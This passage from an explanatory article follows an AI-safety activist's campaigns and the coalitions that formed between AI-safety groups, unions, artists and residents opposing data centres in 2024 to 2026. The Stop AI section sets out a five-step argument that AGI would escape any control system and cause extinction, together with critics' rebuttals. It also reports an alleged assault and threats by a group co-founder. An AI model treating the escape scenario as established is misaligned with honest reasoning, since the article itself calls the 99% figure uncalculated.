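An evaluator for two safety funds was also reluctant, and had told the organisers that he was probably not very interested in Ellen's area or in most of the other projects. Ellen conceded that it had not helped to attack Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety, for supporting AI companies, and he resolved to word such criticism more carefully. But Ellen's politics cannot fully explain the lack of funding, because the whole camp was short of money after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose money had paid for earlier editions. The eleventh edition's fundraiser raised $45,115 of a $300,000 goal. Most of that goal would have gone on stipends for participants in every area.

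One project at the camp did bring AI safety and artists closer together. In the ninth edition, Marcel Mir, a recent law graduate, joined a team that designed a way for developers to disclose their training data under the EU's AI Act, so that copyright holders could see what the companies had used. The team sent its proposal to the EU's AI Office, and artists' organisations took an interest. The camp lists a $10,000 grant from donors linked to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a safety funder, for a project called "Data Disclosure", which appears to be the same one. The fund gave far more, $305,000, to Ellen's theoretical research on why nobody could control AGI.

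Ellen also helped arrange $50,000 for a well-known documentary maker to start a film about AI. The film-maker was working with a screenwriter who had advised the AI committee of the WGA, the American screenwriters' union. Ellen thought a good film at that level would cost at least $1 million and so need a funder willing to take the risk. This is the clearest example of Ellen getting money to someone in the arts, though it paid for persuasion rather than a lawsuit.

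### Waiting for an AI crash

In 2024 Ellen began looking for a moment when outside groups would have more power. In the October 2024 post "An AI crash is our best bet for restricting AI", Ellen predicted that the AI market would crash within a few years. Ellen expected investors to leave and journalists to turn against the companies, whose distracted executives would find it harder to fight new restrictions. Ellen argued that campaigners had to prepare beforehand, because building a movement takes longer than a crash lasts. The post received 20 points on the forum, according to a list of Ellen's posts.

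In an April 2025 post, Ellen wrote that a crash might be close, since new American tariffs could cause a recession and OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year. The post asked donors to fund many different groups at once, including voice actors, tech workers and Christians, partly to stop AI from dividing left and right as climate change had. No crash had come by early December 2026. The advice to fund groups early does not depend on the forecast, since an accident or a scandal could create the same opportunity, but donors who gave because they expected a crash in 2025 would have gained little by hurrying.

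### Stop AI

Ellen was also an organiser of Stop AI, a protest group that used nonviolent civil disobedience. On 14 October 2024 Ellen posted the group's plan to hold a sit-in a week later, blocking the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco office. Members planned to return after each arrest until a judge kept them in jail. At trial they would plead necessity, a defence for people who commit a crime to prevent a greater harm. Ellen wanted them to cite OpenAI's present harms as well as the risk of extinction. Ellen thought the sit-in would draw attention but did not expect a small group to stop AI without the wider alliance.

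The press release put the probability that AGI would cause human extinction above 99%, because nobody can prove that it would stay safe. Ellen admitted that this was "a reasoning leap" and supplied a longer argument:

1. AGI would be able to maintain and reproduce its own machinery, so it would no longer need a living human workforce.
2. Its parts would vary as it copied and redesigned them, and the variants that survived and spread best would become common.
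3. Machines can use temperatures and chemicals that kill people, so this selection would gradually make the environment deadly, whatever goals the designers had chosen.
4. No control system could track all of these effects well enough to correct them.
5. Over a long enough time, extinction would therefore be almost certain.

Critics concentrated on the fourth step. One argued that a capable AI would find ways to fail less often, and could divide itself into independent parts that would restrain any part that went wrong, so the risk need not build up to certainty. Another pointed out that chip factories correct their errors without killing everyone inside. Ellen answered that factories stay safe partly because they depend on living workers, whereas AGI would not depend on them. That explains why an existing safeguard might disappear, but it does not show that every replacement would fail.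 Ellen's collaborators had not yet put their model of the problem into mathematical form, so the 99% figure was not based on a calculation.

The post scored −19 points, while the alliance post had scored 28 a year earlier. Many of the 28 comments on the newer post were about the wording of the press release, which one reader thought would "hurt your cause". On LessWrong, another reader warned that even natural supporters in PauseAI, a larger group that keeps its protests legal, would have to say they disagreed with the 99% claim. This was a serious problem for someone trying to build alliances, because a group that joins a protest has to answer for what the organisers tell the press, whereas an illustrator can join a copyright suit without any opinion about extinction.

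Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported that Stop AI co-founder Sam Kirchner disappeared in November 2025 after allegedly assaulting another leader, Matthew Hall, during a dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence. OpenAI told employees to shelter in place after callers warned police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at its offices. Stop AI later announced that it had removed Kirchner and the other founder, Guido Reichstadter, during 2025. It said that it "has always adhered to nonviolent activism" and that its current leaders were committed to non-violence in their actions and speech.

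No report connects Ellen with the alleged assault or threats. Ellen, who had been advising the group, wrote in December 2025 of feeling responsible for not foreseeing that Kirchner might act this way. Stop AI continued to protest outside AI companies' offices in San Francisco, and in March 2026, according to Goldman, it took part in a local demonstration called "Stop the AI Race".

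## Joint campaigns by AI-safety groups, unions, artists and local residents

Stop AI was a small group whose organisers agreed about the risk of extinction. Ellen's 2023 plan was harder because it called for campaigning alongside people who had never thought about extinction or who considered it a distraction. Several readers of the forum post saw little point in this. They questioned why people trying to save humanity should fund plagiarism lawsuits by artists who did not share that goal.

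One commenter responded by comparing such an alliance to an environmental group siding with residents who oppose a coal plant because of their view rather than the climate. Moving the plant elsewhere would satisfy the residents without reducing carbon emissions. The commenter still thought the group would be "insane" not to support them, because the residents do most of the work, would never have joined a climate campaign, and might in some cases come to care about the climate after meeting people who helped them.

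The alliance holds while one demand, such as "don't build it", serves both groups. It breaks when someone can satisfy one group without the other, for instance by moving the plant or hiding it behind trees. In AI, royalties could satisfy some artists, as a critic of Ellen's lawsuits pointed out, and quieter cooling fans could satisfy some neighbours of a data centre. The analogy also leaves out the workers who would build the plant, who may want clean air too but would lose wages if the campaign succeeded.

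AI-safety groups have joined several broad coalitions since 2024. No known account traces these coalitions to Ellen's post, and many of the organisers came from climate campaigns or trade unions, where such alliances were already familiar.

### Actors and California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence statement on extinction the year before, co-sponsored the bill through its lobbying arm. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, and more than 125 actors, directors and musicians did the same in an open letter.

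The bill did not cover copyright, pay or the use of actors' likenesses, so the performers were supporting a safety measure that did little for their own trade. On 17 September, at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters, Newsom signed two separate laws restricting digital replicas of performers. Twelve days later he vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

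The actors continued to support their allies after Newsom signed the replica laws, with the open letter about a week later. But he could give the actors something they wanted while refusing the safety groups, and the actors' support was not enough to make him sign the safety groups' bill too. In 2025 he signed a milder successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

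### The London march

PauseAI, founded in 2023 to demand a pause in frontier AI development, marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind at the end of February 2026. It organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new British group founded by the former film story editor Harry Atkinson and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated the peak crowd at 300. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen.

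The marchers included children's-book illustrators who objected to AI companies copying their work, a musician who wanted the state to license only legitimate uses of AI, and a computing graduate worried about extinction. Many mentioned data centres and water. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told them that people with these different concerns had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down".

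The two organisers' formal demands differ more than the slogan suggests. Pull the Plug writes in its *About Us* that it is not "anti-AI" and that it objects to undemocratic control by big technology companies. It wants the British government to pay for citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then make binding decisions about AI. An assembly might choose a pause, but it might instead choose better labels on AI-generated pictures and let the companies continue training. That outcome would meet Pull the Plug's demand but not PauseAI's. The government has not agreed to an assembly.

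### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 pause letter, gathered conservative, religious, labour and progressive groups in New Orleans to ratify a joint text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Of its 33 principles, the closest to a pause would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Other principles would make developers liable for defects, forbid chatbots that exploit children's emotional attachment, and let people delete their personal data from training sets.

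The declaration's website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), lists about 40 organisations. Signatories include the AI-safety groups PauseAI and ControlAI, and the labour organisations SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American union federation. Individual supporters ranged from Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, Hardin reported in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026) for the institute.

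This coalition had the widest political range of any described here, partly because it asked little of its members. Signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles, so a union can care about the clauses on children and ignore the one on superintelligence. The principles also omit the cause Ellen wanted to start with. They cover personal data, but none requires companies to ask or pay artists before training on their work.

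Although the teachers' union is a signatory, Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that it has a partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers in AI. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at an event where Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill for a national moratorium on data-centre construction, but she later said the union did not support one.

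The institute published polling in which 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. This is weak evidence of support for a pause, since someone can agree with that and still want faster development. The institute also launched an advertising campaign in five states, with a budget of up to $8 million. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House call its work "AI doomerism" that would help China, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

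By May the Future of Life Institute had also backed a demand from labour. Forty organisations, led by the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and three others, had written to Congress about employers' use of AI, which they feared would weaken workers' rights and lead to discrimination. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) records that the Future of Life Institute and Oxfam America added their names after the letter was submitted. This resembles Ellen's request that the safety community help with other groups' causes on those groups' terms, though signing a letter late takes much less effort than bringing a lawsuit.

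### The National Walkout to Freeze AI

Climate activists and leaders of civil-rights groups and national unions launched Irreplaceable, the campaign with the most ambitious demands, in August 2026. It calls for "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", meaning that the public should decide where companies use AI, the economy should benefit everyone, and no one should develop systems that could threaten human existence.

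The group called a national walkout for 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists National Nurses United, Public Citizen, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement among the partners. Evitable, which also signed the declaration, and Stop the AI Race came from the part of the movement that fears superintelligence. The organisers stated that fear openly near the top of the invitation, where they quoted Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Further down they wrote about stolen work, lost jobs, the climate and surveillance.

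KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported that about two dozen people came to OpenAI's San Francisco office and that activists rallied across 50 cities and campuses. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported that dozens of students took part in New York State, some worried about entry-level jobs and others about classmates who could no longer write an essay. Nobody appears to have published a national count, but fifty rallies the size of San Francisco's would total about 1,200 people. The organisers had invited comparison with the 1982 nuclear freeze rally in Central Park, which drew a million people.

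The walkout produced no freeze. About three weeks later, two groups from the network behind it, Public Citizen and Irreplaceable's education fund, were among the non-profits behind the November lawsuit. In September, before the walkout, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

### Local votes against data centres

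Residents who oppose data centres have won far more than any of these coalitions. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict construction, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They chose some form of restriction or ban in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four communities there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned all data centres.

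The voters worried about water, electricity, noise and the amount of land, and little about what happens inside the data centres. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) described anger over utility costs and pollution, and a fight that Black environmental organisers had waged for years. According to the EA Forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, more than 800 community groups in 49 states now oppose data-centre projects, and none of them is protesting against AI in the abstract. The post advises safety campaigners that useful allies need not share their beliefs.

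AI-safety groups therefore seem to have had little to do with the votes. Where the two movements have overlapped, the safety groups have mostly benefited from the residents' work. Global Action Plan, which coordinated several British demonstrations against data centres on the weekend of the London march, also supported the march. In San Francisco, people at the October walkout held signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

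It is harder to tell whether the residents are slowing AI. According to the forum post, opponents stalled more than $156 billion of construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Yet Mills Rodrigo reports that spending on data-centre construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July. The figures are not directly comparable, because a project's announced value may cover many years of work and include equipment as well as the building. But the July record shows that developers still had plenty of places to build.

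A town can ban a data centre only within its own limits, so the developer can approach the next town. If that town agrees, the first town's residents avoid the noise and keep their water, but the company still trains its model. No study appears to have tracked how many blocked projects were built elsewhere, delayed or abandoned. Delay has some value to people who want AI to advance more slowly, and a developer who loses a site with a good power supply may wait a long time for another.

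A statewide moratorium would be harder to avoid. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governorship after calling for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

Construction unions have led the resistance to such moratoriums. Private spending on non-residential buildings other than data centres, such as offices and factories, was nearly 8% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, so data-centre projects have kept many electricians, plumbers and carpenters in work. A federation of 14 construction unions announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March. Levy's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* describes union members going to packed council meetings to answer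 residents' complaints, which company executives rarely do.

Other unions disagree. Tyler Turner, president of a union of office and professional employees, argued in September that labour should unite against data centres because of the technology they make possible. The electricians earn their income from building data centres, while office workers may lose theirs once the centres are running. A coalition can get both unions to sign a declaration about human control, but it can't write a position on data centres that serves both unions' financial interests. Mills Rodrigo thinks this division explains why national labour leaders have not sided with the seven in ten Americans who oppose a data centre near their home.

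### Arguments over a broad movement

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, regards talk of extinction as remote from people's material concerns. The ballot results fit that view, since campaigners who talked about bills and water won majorities almost everywhere. But the results do not show that mentioning extinction would have lost them the ballots, because nobody has run the same local campaign with and without it. The walkout did mention extinction, but it is a poor comparison because it asked people for much more than a vote.

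People outside the safety community have also complained that it is insular. Ellen wrote in 2025 that leaders of other movements distrusted it for befriending technology executives and seeking large sums from them. The London march is some evidence of change. It drew people who had not followed that week's biggest AI story, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and its speakers included an academic who had won a class action against Apple and hardly mentioned AI.

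Some people in the safety community fear "conflationary alliances", their term for alliances whose members unite around words that each understands differently. One participant in an online discussion, who shared this worry, argued that the policies that would really help, such as an agreement with China to stop frontier development, are so drastic that politicians will adopt them only if they understand that companies are trying to build something more capable than any human. Talk of present harms, the participant argued, usually distracts from that point. The participant would feel differently if a sufficient policy were already politically feasible and needed only more supporters.

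This is a serious objection to Ellen's approach, because a coalition can win only the policies its members are willing to ask for. Voters who want less noise have not given anyone a mandate to negotiate with China. The objection applies less to a smaller step such as SB 1047, which its supporters had already drafted and carried through the legislature before the governor vetoed it.

Another fear is that allies will make safety a partisan issue. The declaration avoided this by recruiting both Bannon and Nader. The walkout's partners lean clearly to the left, and Democrats used the issue of data centres to their advantage in November. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers" and won a Senate seat. A cause identified with Democrats may do well in one election and then stall whenever Republicans hold power. Opinion on data centres, at least, has not split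 along party lines so far, since the 71% majority in Ohio must include people who are not Democrats.

PauseAI replies that even politicians who privately worry about AI will seldom act until voters demand it. Leading the Future, a network of political funds on the companies' side, started with more than $100 million to back candidates who support AI and oppose those who don't, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Campaigners cannot match that money, so they have to offer votes. Brown's and Hinojosa's victories suggest that candidates will take up an AI issue when enough voters care about it, although the issue for these voters was the buildings.

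Irreplaceable hopes to turn such voters' concerns about data centres, electricity bills and layoffs into support for a national law. Under its *Our Plan*, the coalition would agree on a federal agenda in 2027, press every candidate in the 2028 elections, and have binding rules in force by 1 January 2030, including a ban on developing AI that endangers humanity. Some campaigners do not expect to have that long. Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who put a degree on hold and volunteers for PauseAI, believes AI could cause human extinction within two years, according to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*.
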